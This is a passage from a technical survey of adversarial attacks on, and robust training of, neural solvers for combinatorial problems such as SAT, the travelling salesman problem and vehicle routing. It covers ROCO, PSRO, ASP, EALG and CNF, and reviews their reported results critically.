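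When an image is altered, its label is only assumed to stay correct. If the permitted changes are large enough to make a handwritten 3 look like an 8, but the label stays at 3, a classifier that calls the altered picture a 3 will tend to get genuine 8s wrong. Accuracy on altered pictures then conflicts with accuracy on unaltered ones. Sound changes rule out this conflict because the label always matches the altered instance.

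The argument assumes that every instance has a definite correct answer, that the labels are right, and that the network can represent the correct answer for every instance it will be tested on. The last assumption is very demanding. A large enough network could in principle store the answers for all formulas below a given size, since there are finitely many, but their number grows too quickly for this to be practical. If networks of moderate size could decide satisfiability without error as formulas grew, that would contradict a widely held belief in complexity theory.

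The argument also establishes only that a solver with no trade-off exists, and gives no reason to expect training to find one from a limited number of examples. If a network cannot represent the correct answer for every instance, training it on altered instances may reduce its errors on those while increasing them on ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues observed a trade-off in routing, which they attribute mainly to insufficient model capacity.

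The existence argument would also hold for HAC's altered maps, since a solver that always found the best tour would have a gap of zero on every map. The benefit of restricting the changes is practical, because it supplies correct labels for training and guarantees that any apparent error is real.

### How supervised solvers did under attack

Geisler and colleagues tested their changes to SAT formulas on NeuroSAT, a neural network that represents a formula as a graph of literals and clauses and predicts whether it is satisfiable. NeuroSAT is trained by supervised learning on formulas already known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The attack searches for permitted changes that make NeuroSAT's prediction wrong.

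Changing 0.2% of the literals in satisfiable formulas was enough to reduce NeuroSAT's recall, the share of those formulas it correctly identifies, to below 50%. Every altered formula keeps its original solution and is therefore still satisfiable, so these errors cannot come from wrong labels.

They then continued training NeuroSAT on data that included adversarial formulas, known as adversarial fine-tuning. The tests covered formulas with 100 to 300 variables, with and without an attack, and formulas from SATLIB, a public benchmark library.

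| Test formulas | Accuracy before | Accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100–300 variables | 64.4% | 67.0% |
| 100–300 variables, under attack | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| SATLIB | 66.1% | 63.7% |

The gain of 2.6 percentage points on the larger formulas suggests that training on small local changes to formulas can help a solver handle larger ones. The gain is modest, though, and accuracy under attack remained low. If half the formulas are satisfiable, guessing would achieve 50%. Accuracy on SATLIB, a separate source of formulas, fell by 2.4 points, but the error bars are wide, so the true effect could be a small loss or none.

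Adversarial fine-tuning gives the solver additional examples, which might improve accuracy even if they were not hard. A control for the amount of data is therefore important for claims about hardness, and Geisler and colleagues included one that received 10% more ordinary data.

Strong perturbations also harmed training, and Geisler and colleagues had to cut the share of literals that the attack could change in satisfiable formulas from 5% to 1%. The labels were correct at both strengths, so a correct label alone does not make an adversarial instance useful for training. One possible explanation is that heavily altered formulas differ too much from the ones the solver has to handle, or are too hard for it to learn from at that stage.

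Their two TSP solvers were also supervised. One decides whether a map has a tour within a given length, and the other predicts which edges belong to the best tour. The attack on the second solver inserts cities to make its predicted edges differ as much as possible from those of the new optimum. Geisler and colleagues found that the SAT and TSP solvers they assessed generalised poorly to small changes in the instance. They did not run these attacks on solvers trained by reinforcement learning, such as POMO, so the fine-tuning results may not carry over to such solvers.

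### Changes that cannot make the optimum worse

A weaker guarantee, that the change does not raise the optimal cost, is easier to obtain and still exposes errors. *Mind Your Solver! On Adversarial Attack and Defense for Combinatorial Optimization* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROCO (Robust Combinatorial Optimization), a framework that makes only changes with this guarantee. In a scheduling problem, for example, it removes the requirement that one job must finish before another starts. Every schedule that was valid before is still valid, so the best finishing time cannot get later. If the solver's new schedule takes longer than its original one, the solver has made an error.

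Write $C(Q)$ for the cost of the solver's solution to problem $Q$, $C^*(Q)$ for the optimal cost, and $Q'$ for the altered problem. The guarantee is $C^*(Q') \le C^*(Q)$. No solution can beat the optimum, so $C^*(Q) \le C(Q)$, and it follows that

$$\text{gap}(Q') = \frac{C(Q')}{C^*(Q')} - 1 \;\ge\; \frac{C(Q')}{C(Q)} - 1 .$$

The percentage rise in the cost of the solver's solution is therefore a lower bound on its optimality gap on the altered instance. ROCO's lower bound comes from comparing one solver's results on two related instances, whereas HAC's comes from comparing two solvers on one map.

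In the asymmetric TSP, the permitted change is to halve one distance. Suppose a rule always goes to the nearest unvisited city. The distances A→B, B→C, C→D and D→A are each 3, A→C is 4, D→B is 6, B→A is 5, and the rest are at least 4. Starting from A, the rule follows the tour A→B→C→D→A, which has length 12. If A→C is halved from 4 to 2, the rule goes to C first, then to D, and must finish with the long trips D→B and B→A. Its tour now has length 2 + 3 + 6 + 5 = 16, which is 33% longer, although the old tour is still available and still has length 12.

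The method can miss failures that don't raise the solver's objective value. If a change lowers the optimal tour length from 12 to 10 and the solver still returns a tour of length 12, its gap on the new instance is 20%, but the measured rise in objective value is zero. An attack that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that a solver is robust.

Lu and colleagues treat the solver as a black box, so they need only its output and can attack conventional programs as well as neural networks. They compared four ways of choosing the changes. Random sampling tries several random sets of changes and keeps the most damaging. Optimum-guided search keeps the best few partial attacks at every step. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a less damaging change to avoid getting stuck. The fourth method trains a neural attacker by reinforcement learning, and the reward is the increase in the objective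 value of the solver's solution. The table gives the neural attacker's results on instances with 100 jobs or 100 cities, where it could make up to 20 changes.

| Problem | Solver | Average rise in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Shortest Job First | 0.54% |
| Job scheduling | Critical Path | 9.24% |
| Job scheduling | Tetris | 15.41% |
| Asymmetric TSP | Nearest neighbour | 5.02% |
| Asymmetric TSP | Furthest insertion | 4.87% |
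| Asymmetric TSP | MatNet (learned) | 1.98% |
| Asymmetric TSP | LKH3 | 0.63% |

A small rise under attack does not mean that a solver is good, because a solver that already does badly may have less room to get worse. Tetris, a rule that packs jobs according to their duration and resource needs, had the largest rise in the scheduling tests. Yet its schedules under attack still finished earlier on average than those of Shortest Job First without any attack.

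MatNet, the only learned solver in this comparison, was more robust than the two greedy rules but less robust than LKH3. Its tours on the unaltered 100-city instances were already about 5% longer than LKH3's. With the rise under attack included, its gap on the altered instances was 7% or more, so the 1.98% in the table considerably underestimates how far it was from the optimum.

Random sampling was often nearly as effective as the trained attacker. On the same instances, it raised Tetris's finishing time by 13.27%, compared with 15.41% for the trained attacker. Much of the damage evidently comes from weaknesses that are easy to find. The averages cover only 10 instances for scheduling and 20 for the asymmetric TSP, so small differences between attackers mean little.

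Even exact solvers can do worse when their time is short. Lu and colleagues tested Gurobi on a coverage problem that aims to cover as much valuable material as possible without covering too many unwanted items. The attack added valuable elements to unused sets, which can only raise the best achievable value. With a one-second limit, the value Gurobi found on the smallest instances fell 24%, from 18.89 to 14.27. On the two larger sizes, with limits of two and five seconds, it fell by about 12%. When elements were added at random, without searching for damaging additions, the value rose at all three sizes, as expected when a problem is made easier.

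With no time limit, Gurobi took much longer on the altered instances than on the originals. These instances were hard because they slowed Gurobi's search, whereas an instance is hard for a neural network when it leads the network to choose the wrong city. *ROCO*, the version of the work that appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2023, covers 14 combinations of solver and problem and also reports losses of over 20% for Gurobi under a time limit.

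Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework works only for problems that a graph can represent and that allow a type of change that never worsens the optimum. Halving one distance works for MatNet but not for a solver that reads only coordinates, such as POMO, because moving a city to shorten one trip also changes its distances to the other cities and may lengthen some of them.

### Defending the solver by changing the instance

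Lu and colleagues tried a defence that makes the opposite kinds of changes to the attack. It adds scheduling requirements instead of removing them, and doubles some distances instead of halving them, to steer the solver away from poor choices. A second neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses these changes. Any schedule that meets the added requirements is also valid without them, and a tour found with the doubled distances is still a valid tour, so the defender can compute the solution's true objective value on the instance the defender received.

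The defence undid part of the damage in scheduling. On 100-job instances, the attack had raised Critical Path's finishing time by 9.25%, and the defence reduced the increase to 4.34%. For Tetris, the increase fell from 15.34% to 12.80%. On the asymmetric TSP with 100 cities, MatNet's tours were 1.79% longer than on the original instances without the defence and 2.18% shorter with it. The halved distances may have made shorter tours possible, so some of that improvement could come from the attack itself. The defender also runs the solver on many variants of each instance, and giving the undefended solver the same number of attempts might have narrowed the gap.

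The solver's parameters stay fixed, so each new instance needs its own search for helpful changes. Lu and colleagues leave iterative adversarial training, including its use with learned solvers, to future work.

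## What happens when the instance generator is trained against the solver?

ROCO and HAC make hard instances by altering existing ones, one at a time. A more ambitious approach trains a second neural network, the generator, which turns random numbers into complete instances. The generator's parameters define a distribution of instances, and training adjusts those parameters so that the solver does badly on it.

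*Learning to Sample Hard Instances for Graph Algorithms* introduced HiSampler, an early generator of this kind. HiSampler learns which inputs are hard for a graph algorithm without using features chosen by experts, but the algorithm stays fixed. If the solver also learns from the generated instances, each network's training depends on the current state of the other. Researchers analyse this as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

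### From Yao's principle to adversarial training

In this game one side chooses a solver $S$ and the other chooses an instance $x$. The score is the solver's gap $G(S,x)$, which the first side tries to make small and the second large. Either side may choose at random, the first from a distribution $p$ over solvers and the second from a distribution $q$ over instances. Yao's minimax principle, an application of von Neumann's theorem on zero-sum games, states that for finite sets of solvers and instances

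$$\min_p \max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{S \sim p}\, G(S,x) \;=\; \max_q \min_S \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\, G(S,x) .$$

The left side is the lowest worst-case gap that a random choice of solver can guarantee. The right side is the largest average gap that a distribution of instances can force on every solver.

A solver trained only on the hardest distribution, as the principle suggests, can be weak on other distributions, so the generator and the solver both have to learn. Zuzic, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training*, explain why using rock-paper-scissors. The hardest opponent picks each move at random with equal probability. Against that opponent, always playing rock works as well as any other strategy, but a player who learned to do so would lose every game to an opponent who always plays paper.

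They tested this on AdWords, the problem of selling advertising slots that arrive one at a time. Each advertiser has a budget and bids on each slot, and the algorithm must assign each slot before seeing later bids. Suppose two advertisers each have a budget of 1 and both bid 1 on the first slot. If the algorithm gives it to the first advertiser, and only that advertiser bids on the second slot, revenue is 1 when it could have been 2. The competitive ratio is the revenue divided by the best possible revenue with all bids known in advance, here 0.5. AdWords is a useful test because the best guarantee is already known. When bids are small compared with budgets, no algorithm can guarantee a ratio above $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.632, and an algorithm called MSVV achieves this.

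Their system, YaoLearner, has an adversary network that turns random noise into an instance, a complete table of bids for 25 slots and 5 advertisers. It stores successful attacks in a list. For each update, it draws 100 stored instances and trains the algorithm on the one with the lowest ratio. Every 100 rounds, it compares 100 new instances with 100 stored ones and adds the hardest to the list. It then resets the adversary to random parameters so the next search does not depend on the last.

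On thick-z, a pattern on which a greedy rule that always sells to the highest bidder does badly, the trained algorithm earned 71% of the best possible revenue, compared with 64% for the greedy rule and 72% for MSVV. It also generalised to a larger problem with 400 slots and 20 advertisers, though less well, earning 65% compared with 55% for the greedy rule and 69% for MSVV. Zuzic and colleagues trained another algorithm only on thick-z and one other known hard pattern. As the rock-paper-scissors example predicts, it did well on those two patterns but poorly on nearly random inputs that were easy for the other algorithms.

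They also mixed adversarial instances with "power-law" instances, which imitate typical advertising markets. The table gives the competitive ratio for each mixture, with 5 advertisers.

| Training data | Power-law instances | Thick-z instances |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law only | 0.989 | 0.622 |
| 95% power-law, 5% adversarial | 0.985 | 0.687 |
| 90% power-law, 10% adversarial | 0.984 | 0.708 |
| Adversarial only | 0.878 | 0.714 |

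Making 10% of the training adversarial gave almost all the benefit on thick-z and worsened results on ordinary instances by half a percentage point. Training only on adversarial instances worsened results on ordinary instances by eleven points and added little further benefit on thick-z. These ratios are averages on particular test patterns. Nobody can compute the true worst case even at this small size, so the evidence for robustness comes from the hardest instances anyone has found.

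### Rewarding a generator for the solver's failures

Xin and colleagues (2022) applied a learned generator to routing in GANCO (Generative Adversarial Neural Combinatorial Optimization). GANCO alternates between training the generator by reinforcement learning to find distributions that are hard for a construction solver and training the solver on those distributions.

The generator can learn by the same method as the solver. Let $P_\gamma$ be the generator's distribution over maps, with adjustable parameters $\gamma$. The gradient of the solver's average gap is

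$$\nabla_\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_\gamma} G(S,x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_\gamma} \big( G(S,x) \, \nabla_\gamma \log P_\gamma(x) \big).$$

Training follows this gradient upwards, which makes maps with large gaps more likely. Unlike HAC, this method needs only the solver's score on each map, so like ROCO's attacks, it also works on conventional programs. In wider research on training environments, some designers reward the generator for regret instead of the gap. Regret is the difference between what the solver achieved and the best achievable result.

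*Adversarial Generative Flow Network for Solving Vehicle Routing Problems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "adversarial" in a different sense. Its second network evaluates solutions rather than creating instances. It learns to distinguish the solver's own routes from routes improved by local search, and its output becomes part of the solver's reward. Li and colleagues use a learned instance generator, but they train it first, without an adversary, and then freeze it.

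### Why simple alternation can go in circles

If each network learns only from the latest version of the other, training may never settle. An invented example with two solvers and two distributions shows why. The entries are average optimality gaps.

| | Uniform maps | Clustered maps |
|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 2% | 10% |
| Solver B | 8% | 4% |

Suppose training starts with solver A and uniform maps. The generator moves to clustered maps, where A's gap is 10%. The solver adapts and becomes B, which cuts the gap to 4%. The generator then returns to uniform maps, where B's gap is 8%, and the solver becomes A again. Each step is the best response to the one before, but after four steps both networks are back where they started.

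Random choice removes the incentive to keep switching. If the solver side uses A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, its average gap is 6% on either kind of map:

$$\tfrac13 \times 2 + \tfrac23 \times 8 = 6, \qquad \tfrac13 \times 10 + \tfrac23 \times 4 = 6.$$

If the generator produces each kind of map half the time, both solvers also average 6%. Neither side can do better by changing its own mixture, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. To find it, both sides have to keep their earlier strategies available.

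### Policy Space Response Oracles

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Improving Generalization Ability of TSP Solvers*, applied this idea with Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a method from multi-agent reinforcement learning. PSRO keeps a collection of solvers and a collection of instance distributions, and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the average gap of every solver on every distribution, and enter the results in a payoff table.
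2. Compute the equilibrium mixture for each side of the table.
3. Train a new solver to do well on the generator's mixture, and a new generator to make the solvers' mixture do badly. These are the two best responses.
4. Add both to the collections, fill in the missing entries, and repeat.

In the invented example, the next solver, C, trains on equal numbers of uniform and clustered maps. Suppose its gap is 3% on uniform maps and 5% on clustered ones. C then averages 4% on the mixture, where A and B each average 6%. In the new equilibrium, the solver side uses C two thirds of the time and B one third, and no longer uses A. The gap it can guarantee falls from 6% to about 4.7%.

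Keeping the uniform maps in the table prevents the cycle. A new solver that no longer worked well on them would score badly on half of its training mixture, so the generator can no longer win by going back to an old distribution. If each side had finitely many strategies and PSRO always found an exact best response, it would eventually stop at an equilibrium because it would run out of new strategies to add. Neural networks find only approximate best responses, so this argument is a reason for optimism but doesn't guarantee that they will reach an equilibrium.

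A measure called exploitability tracks how far the two sides are from equilibrium. Write $\sigma_S$ for the solvers' mixture and $\sigma_D$ for the distributions' mixture. In terms of gaps,

$$\text{exploitability} = \tfrac12 \Big( \max_P G(\sigma_S, P) - \min_S G(S, \sigma_D) \Big),$$

where $P$ ranges over the generator's possible distributions. If the solver side always uses A and the generator always produces uniform maps, exploitability is half of 10 − 2, or 4 percentage points. At the first equilibrium it is zero as long as A and B are the only solvers. Once C is possible it becomes half of 6 − 4, or 1 point, which shows that there is still something to gain.

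Wang, Yang and colleagues ran PSRO for 15 rounds on maps of 20, 50 and 100 cities. Exploitability and the combined solver's gap both fell at all three sizes, which supports the claim that the game was approaching an equilibrium. However, as with any min-max objective, low exploitability does not guarantee good performance on layouts outside the generator's range.

The equilibrium usually put nearly all its weight on one to three solvers. At test time, Wang, Yang and colleagues combine these by averaging their probabilities for each next move. This takes longer, since every solver in the mixture has to run at every step. It also weakens the theoretical guarantee, which applies to picking one solver at random for a whole instance. A tour built from averaged moves may differ from any tour the solvers would have produced alone.

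### How well did the game-trained solver generalise?

The solver in these experiments, LIH, starts from a complete tour and improves it step by step, unlike the construction solvers POMO and the Attention Model. The generator starts from uniformly distributed cities and adds Gaussian noise to each coordinate. A small neural network learns how much noise to add, up to a fixed limit.

On generated maps of 100 cities, with 3,000 improvement steps, the ordinary solver had a gap of 6.24% and the game-trained one had a gap of 2.77%. At 50 cities the difference was negligible, 0.92% against 0.88%. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe the test maps as unseen, but they made them the same way the generator does, by adding Gaussian noise to uniform points. The test therefore covers new amounts of noise within a familiar type of layout.

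TSPLIB should be a harder test. On 36 of its maps, with 51 to 299 cities, the average gap fell from 17.12% for the ordinary solver to 5.13% for the game-trained one. A second version, which began from an already trained solver, reached 5.49%. These are large improvements, but they depend heavily on the tour from which the solver starts:

| Starting tour | Average TSPLIB gap of the game-trained solver |
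|---|---|
| Random | 221.18% |
| Nearest insertion | 16.77% |
| Random insertion | 14.13% |
| Farthest insertion | 6.70% |

The three insertion rules are simple hand-designed methods that build a tour by adding cities one at a time. With nearest insertion, the game-trained solver roughly matched the ordinary solver's 17.12%. On the map pr226, for instance, its tour length was 97,357 and the ordinary solver's was 97,348.

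The published tour lengths also suggest that the networks did little on the larger maps. On each of the 23 maps with more than 101 cities, the two game-trained versions have identical tour lengths in the main results. Tour lengths from separately trained networks would be unlikely to match exactly unless both networks had left the starting tour almost unchanged. Much of the fall from 17.12% to 5.13% therefore probably comes from better starting tours, and the TSPLIB result is weak evidence that training through the game helps.

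### Adding a flexible generator and a size curriculum

*ASP* (Adaptive Staircase PSRO; Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to construction solvers and to several instance sizes. The goal was a single solver that works across many layouts and sizes.

ASP replaces the Gaussian noise with a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms simple random points into more complicated patterns and can be run backwards. The generator's gradient requires the probability of each map it produces, and the earlier method could only approximate this by sampling. A flow gives it exactly. If $x = f(z)$ and $z$ is uniform on the unit square, the density at $x$ is

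$$p(x) = \left| \det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(x)}{\partial x} \right| .$$

If $f$ squeezes a region into half its area, the points there become twice as dense. In principle, a flow can produce tight clusters and other shapes that added noise cannot.

The size curriculum starts at 20 cities and rises in steps of 20 to 100. At each size, ASP first runs the solver-generator game. It then compares the solver's gap with a threshold, which for the TSP is 0.5% for POMO and 3% for the Attention Model. If the gap is below the threshold, training moves up a size. Otherwise ASP trains the solver again on all the sizes so far, concentrating on those where the gap has just risen or has varied a lot between rounds. After five unsuccessful attempts, training moves up anyway.

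Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the resulting solvers on uniform maps with added Gaussian noise. They used a single ASP solver for every size, but a separate model of each ordinary solver for 20, 50 and 100 cities.

| Solver | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | 5.95% | 65.77% | 53.30% | 41.67% |
| Attention Model with ASP | 1.81% | 3.98% | 5.60% | 3.79% |
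| POMO | 0.01% | 0.42% | 2.81% | 1.09% |
| POMO with ASP | 0.09% | 0.59% | 1.67% | 0.78% |

The weak solver gained far more than the strong one. POMO became slightly worse at 20 and 50 cities, so its average improved only because of its gains at 100 cities. Since one model replaced three, a small loss at individual sizes may still be worthwhile. POMO's average improved by about 28%, although the study's text reports 49.4%.

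The Attention Model's initial gap of 41.67% is suspiciously high, which makes its improvement less impressive than it looks. Two years earlier, Wang, Yang and colleagues tested an ordinary Attention Model on maps generated the same way and found gaps of 0.58%, 2.61% and 8.23% at the three sizes. The average, 3.8%, matches the model's gap after ASP training in the later study. Farthest insertion had similar gaps in both studies, so the test maps were probably about equally hard.

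The two Attention Models in the ASP comparison also differed in size and training. The ordinary one had three encoder layers and trained for 100 epochs, while the ASP one had nine layers and trained for 600. Wang, Yu and colleagues tried to match them, but the larger model trained very badly on uniform maps, and the version trained on 100 cities had a gap of 312% when tested on 100 cities. The three-layer model failed to train under ASP. ASP may well make a large Attention Model easier to train, but we can't separate that benefit from better generalisation using the table.

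### What did the adversary add?

POMO gives a cleaner comparison, because both versions had the same network and training settings. On 35 TSPLIB maps, ASP reduced POMO's average gap only from 3.37% to 3.23%. The individual results varied widely:

| TSPLIB map | POMO | POMO with ASP |
|---|---|---|
| d198 | 25.9% | 12.4% |
| pr226 | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| pr264 | 5.4% | 13.2% |

POMO did better with ASP on 12 of the maps, worse on 20 and the same on 3. The average improved only because of the large gain on d198. Without that map, the average would have risen by about a quarter of a percentage point.

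An experiment without the generator helps explain why ASP changed so little. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained POMO on uniform maps of all five sizes at once. It nearly matched ASP on the TSP and was only a little worse on the CVRP. Most of POMO's improvement on generated maps therefore seems to come from training on several sizes, which does not require an adversary. The same mixture failed for the Attention Model on the TSP, so ASP's more gradual schedule can matter for a solver that is difficult to train.

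The generator's output supports the same conclusion. The distributions that ASP found hard for the two solvers barely differed from uniform, and Wang, Yu and colleagues compare them to a form of data augmentation. A possible reason is the generator's reward. To avoid solving every generated map exactly, ASP can train the generator on raw tour length instead of the gap, which favours maps as spread out as the uniform ones. A clustered map may have a large gap, but its tour is short, so this reward can steer even a flexible generator away from layouts that the solver handles badly.

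ASP did better on the CVRP benchmark, where POMO's average gap over 53 instances fell from 6.10% to 3.32%. Five instances account for about three quarters of the improvement. In four of those, each vehicle serves only three or four customers on average, compared with about ten in a typical 100-customer training instance. The smaller instances in the curriculum use vehicles with less capacity, and training on their shorter routes may have helped more than the adversarial layouts did.

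### Language models that write both sides

In more recent work, a language model writes both the instance generator and the solver as computer programs. *EALG* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), later renamed ACEvo, uses one prompt to write programs that generate instances and another to write heuristics that solve them. The objective is still to find the heuristic with the smallest gap on the hardest instances, but neither the generator nor the heuristic has trained parameters or uses gradients.

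EALG improves either the instance generator or the heuristic while holding the other side fixed. To improve the generator, the language model rewrites it, perhaps adding spirals or clusters, and the system measures whether the fixed heuristic's gap has grown. To improve the heuristic, the model rewrites it, and the system measures whether the gap has shrunk on fixed instances. After each change, the model compares the old and new programs and writes notes on what went wrong or could improve, which go into later prompts. Unlike PSRO, EALG does not compute an equilibrium mixture over past opponents, so there is still a risk that the generator and heuristic will cycle.

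The programs that EALG wrote generated TSP maps that were much harder for existing methods than standard ones. Duan and colleagues compared several versions of guided local search, which repeatedly improves a tour and penalises some of its edges to avoid getting stuck. KGLS is a version designed by hand, while a language model wrote key parts of ReEvo's version.

| Heuristic and test maps | 400 cities | 600 cities | 800 cities | 1,000 cities |
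|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGLS, standard maps | 0.85% | 1.25% | 1.50% | 1.65% |
| ReEvo, standard maps | 0.81% | 1.25% | 1.52% | 1.72% |
| KGLS, hard maps | 7.29% | 6.81% | 9.02% | 7.79% |
| ReEvo, hard maps | 7.31% | 6.89% | 9.04% | 7.85% |
| EALG, hard maps | 5.49% | 5.73% | 8.22% | 7.67% |

EALG's own heuristic had the smallest gap on the hard maps at every size, but its lead shrank from 1.8 percentage points at 400 cities to 0.12 at 1,000. It also had an advantage because it had developed alongside the generator that made the test maps. The original paper gives no gap for it on standard maps, so the comparison does not show whether the heuristic improved in general or adapted to maps from one generator.

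Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern on the orienteering problem, in which a traveller collects as much reward as possible within a limited distance. EALG's heuristic collected between 0.5% and 6.4% more reward than ReEvo's on EALG's hard instances of 100 to 700 locations. These test instances again came from the generator that the heuristic was trained against. The generators are more clearly useful as a source of difficult benchmarks, since KGLS and ReEvo had no part in producing the hard maps and still did several times worse on them.

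## Does hard-instance training make a solver worse on ordinary instances?

The first tests of HAC and of EALG's heuristic left out ordinary maps, so they could not show whether the training worsened performance on them. Zhou and colleagues measured this directly and found that vanilla adversarial training made POMO clearly worse on clean instances and on unseen layouts. Methods that kept clean instances in the training data lost much less performance on them and improved on unseen layouts.

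### What vanilla adversarial training did to POMO

Zhou and colleagues started with POMO models that had finished ordinary training on uniform maps. They trained these models further using their modified version of the HAC attack, on 5 million instances at 100 cities and 2.5 million at 200. In the vanilla form, this further training used only the altered instances. Each test covered 1,000 instances, with POMO's usual eight copies of each map. They compared the results with those of Concorde for the TSP and hybrid genetic search (HGS), a strong conventional heuristic, for the CVRP.

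The table gives average gaps. "Under attack" means that the attack targeted the solver being tested.

| Problem | POMO, clean | Vanilla, clean | POMO, under attack | Vanilla, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 100 cities | 0.144% | 0.365% | 35.803% | 0.330% |
| TSP, 200 cities | 0.736% | 2.151% | 63.477% | 1.154% |
| CVRP, 100 customers | 1.209% | 1.456% | 3.983% | 0.935% |
| CVRP, 200 customers | 2.122% | 3.249% | 16.173% | 1.435% |

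The attack severely degrades a TSP solver trained without adversarial instances. Vanilla adversarial training removes almost all of this damage, but the solver's gap on clean instances grows to about two and a half times its old size at 100 cities and nearly three times at 200. The CVRP solver's clean gap grows less, by a fifth at 100 customers and about half at 200.

The last column shows that, after vanilla training, the gap under attack is lower than the clean gap in all four rows, and less than half of it at 200 customers. An attack should raise a solver's gap, so this one has stopped finding instances that are hard for the solver, even though it still targets the solver's current parameters.

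A side experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests why. They ran ant colony optimisation, a conventional search method with no training, on 100-city maps. Its gap fell from 20.31% on clean maps to 10.92% on maps made by attacking POMO. When a neural network guided the search, the gap rose from 5.08% to 9.71%. So the attacked maps seem to be hard for networks that learned from uniform points but fairly easy for other methods. Once POMO has trained on millions of them, it probably handles them better than the uniform maps that have dropped out of its training. The low gap under attack therefore shows that this attack no longer works, but a different one might still find bad failures.

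Vanilla training also made POMO worse on maps that were neither uniform nor attacked. Zhou and colleagues used two such layouts, both made by altering uniform points. "Rotation" turns a subset of the cities about the origin by a random angle. "Explosion" picks a random centre and pushes the nearby cities outwards, leaving a hole in the map. On 100-city maps, vanilla training raised POMO's gap from 0.471% to 0.640% on rotation and from 0.238% to 0.364% on explosion. On uniform 200-city maps, it raised the same 100-city models' gap from 1.658% to 2.667%.

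The rotation and explosion layouts are both mild departures from uniform. Untreated POMO has a gap of under 0.5% on either, while the Attention Model had gaps of up to 20% in Zhang and colleagues' cluster test. The comparison is loose because the solvers differ, but good results on rotation and explosion do not guarantee good results on tightly clustered maps.

### Three copies that share the training

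Zhou and colleagues developed the Collaborative Neural Framework (CNF) to avoid the loss on clean instances. It makes several copies of one pretrained solver, usually three, and trains them together. At test time, every copy solves the instance and CNF returns the best solution. The copies diverge during training because each samples its tours at random, so the attacks on them soon produce different maps.

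CNF makes two kinds of adversarial instance. A local attack changes a map to make one particular copy do worse, as in vanilla training. A global attack changes the map to make the group do worse. At each step, it finds the copy with the shortest tour on the current map and moves the cities to make that copy do worse. Suppose the three tours have lengths 8.1, 8.3 and 8.6. CNF returns the shortest, so lengthening the third copy's tour would not change the result. If the attack lengthens the first copy's tour to 8.5, CNF returns 8.3, and the next step targets the second copy.

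Each clean map in a training batch then has three local versions and one global version, so a fifth of the pool is clean. A small network called the router assigns instances to the copies. It takes as input the instances and a table of the tour lengths each copy achieved, and scores every pairing of instance and copy. Each copy trains on the instances with its highest scores. All copies receive the same number of instances, which prevents one strong copy from taking most of the training while the others stagnate.

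The router itself learns by reinforcement learning. Let $R_{ij}$ be the length of copy $j$'s tour on instance $i$ before an update, and $R'_{ij}$ the length afterwards. The reward for assigning instance $i$ is

$$r_i = \min_j R_{ij} - \min_j R'_{ij},$$

which is positive only if the group's best tour became shorter. If the lengths go from 8.2, 8.4 and 8.5 to 8.2, 8.1 and 8.5, the reward is 0.1. A copy that improves from 8.5 to 8.3 in the same situation earns nothing, since the group already had a tour of 8.2. The router is needed only in training, and CNF discards it before testing.

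Zhou and colleagues compared CNF with other ways of training three copies, including HAC and diversity training, which pushes the copies to respond differently to changes in the input. The results below are for the TSP with 100 cities.

| Training method, three copies each | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.255% | 0.243% |
| Diversity training | 0.255% | 0.254% |
| HAC | 0.135% | 0.316% |
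| CNF with a simple greedy rule in place of the router | 0.187% | 0.280% |
| CNF | 0.118% | 0.217% |

CNF is best in both columns. The router accounts for a good part of this, as the greedy version shows. In a separate ablation, removing the router hurt performance more than removing the global attack did.

CNF did not have the smallest gap in every test. On the CVRP with 200 customers, HAC had a smaller gap on clean instances (1.974% against CNF's 2.031%), though CNF did better under attack (1.198% against 1.367%). TRS, another ensemble method, adapted from image classification, beat CNF on clean 100-city maps with a gap of 0.098%. On maps made by attacking the original POMO, however, its gap was 0.528%, against 0.236% for CNF. Choosing between TRS and CNF therefore still involves a trade-off, but a much smaller one than the one in the table for vanilla training.

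Zhou and colleagues also tested the framework with a different solver, MatNet on the asymmetric TSP, and a different attack, that of Lu and colleagues. They report good results on both clean and attacked instances.

### How much comes from taking the best of three?

CNF had a smaller clean gap than POMO (0.118% against 0.144%), but it used three models to POMO's one, and a group's score counts only the best solution on each instance. The difference therefore doesn't establish that training on hard instances improves performance on ordinary ones.

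In an invented example, three models each solve the same three maps. Every model has a gap of 0.1% on one map and 0.4% on the other two, and each does best on a different map. Each model averages 0.3%, but the group scores 0.1% because only the best tour for each map counts. Running all three does produce better tours, but it takes three times the computation, and the group's lower gap does not show whether adversarial training helped.

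Zhou and colleagues don't report the proper comparison, which would be with three POMO models that had no adversarial training, or with one POMO model given three times as many attempts. They did test vanilla training with both one copy and three, which allows a rough estimate. On clean 100-city maps, going from one copy to three cut the vanilla gap by 30%, from 0.365% to 0.255%. If ordinary POMO improved in the same proportion, three models would have a gap of about 0.10%. The table applies this calculation to every type of test map, using models trained on 100 cities.

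| Test maps | POMO, one model | POMO, three models (estimate) | Vanilla, three | HAC, three | CNF, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 100 cities | 0.144% | 0.10% | 0.255% | 0.135% | 0.118% |
| Uniform, 50 cities | 0.064% | 0.04% | 0.085% | 0.038% | 0.036% |
| Uniform, 200 cities | 1.658% | 1.47% | 2.362% | 1.414% | 1.383% |
| Rotation, 100 cities | 0.471% | 0.37% | 0.508% | 0.204% | 0.193% |
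| Explosion, 100 cities | 0.238% | 0.17% | 0.263% | 0.107% | 0.084% |
| Rotation, 200 cities | 2.936% | 2.69% | 3.176% | 2.184% | 2.055% |
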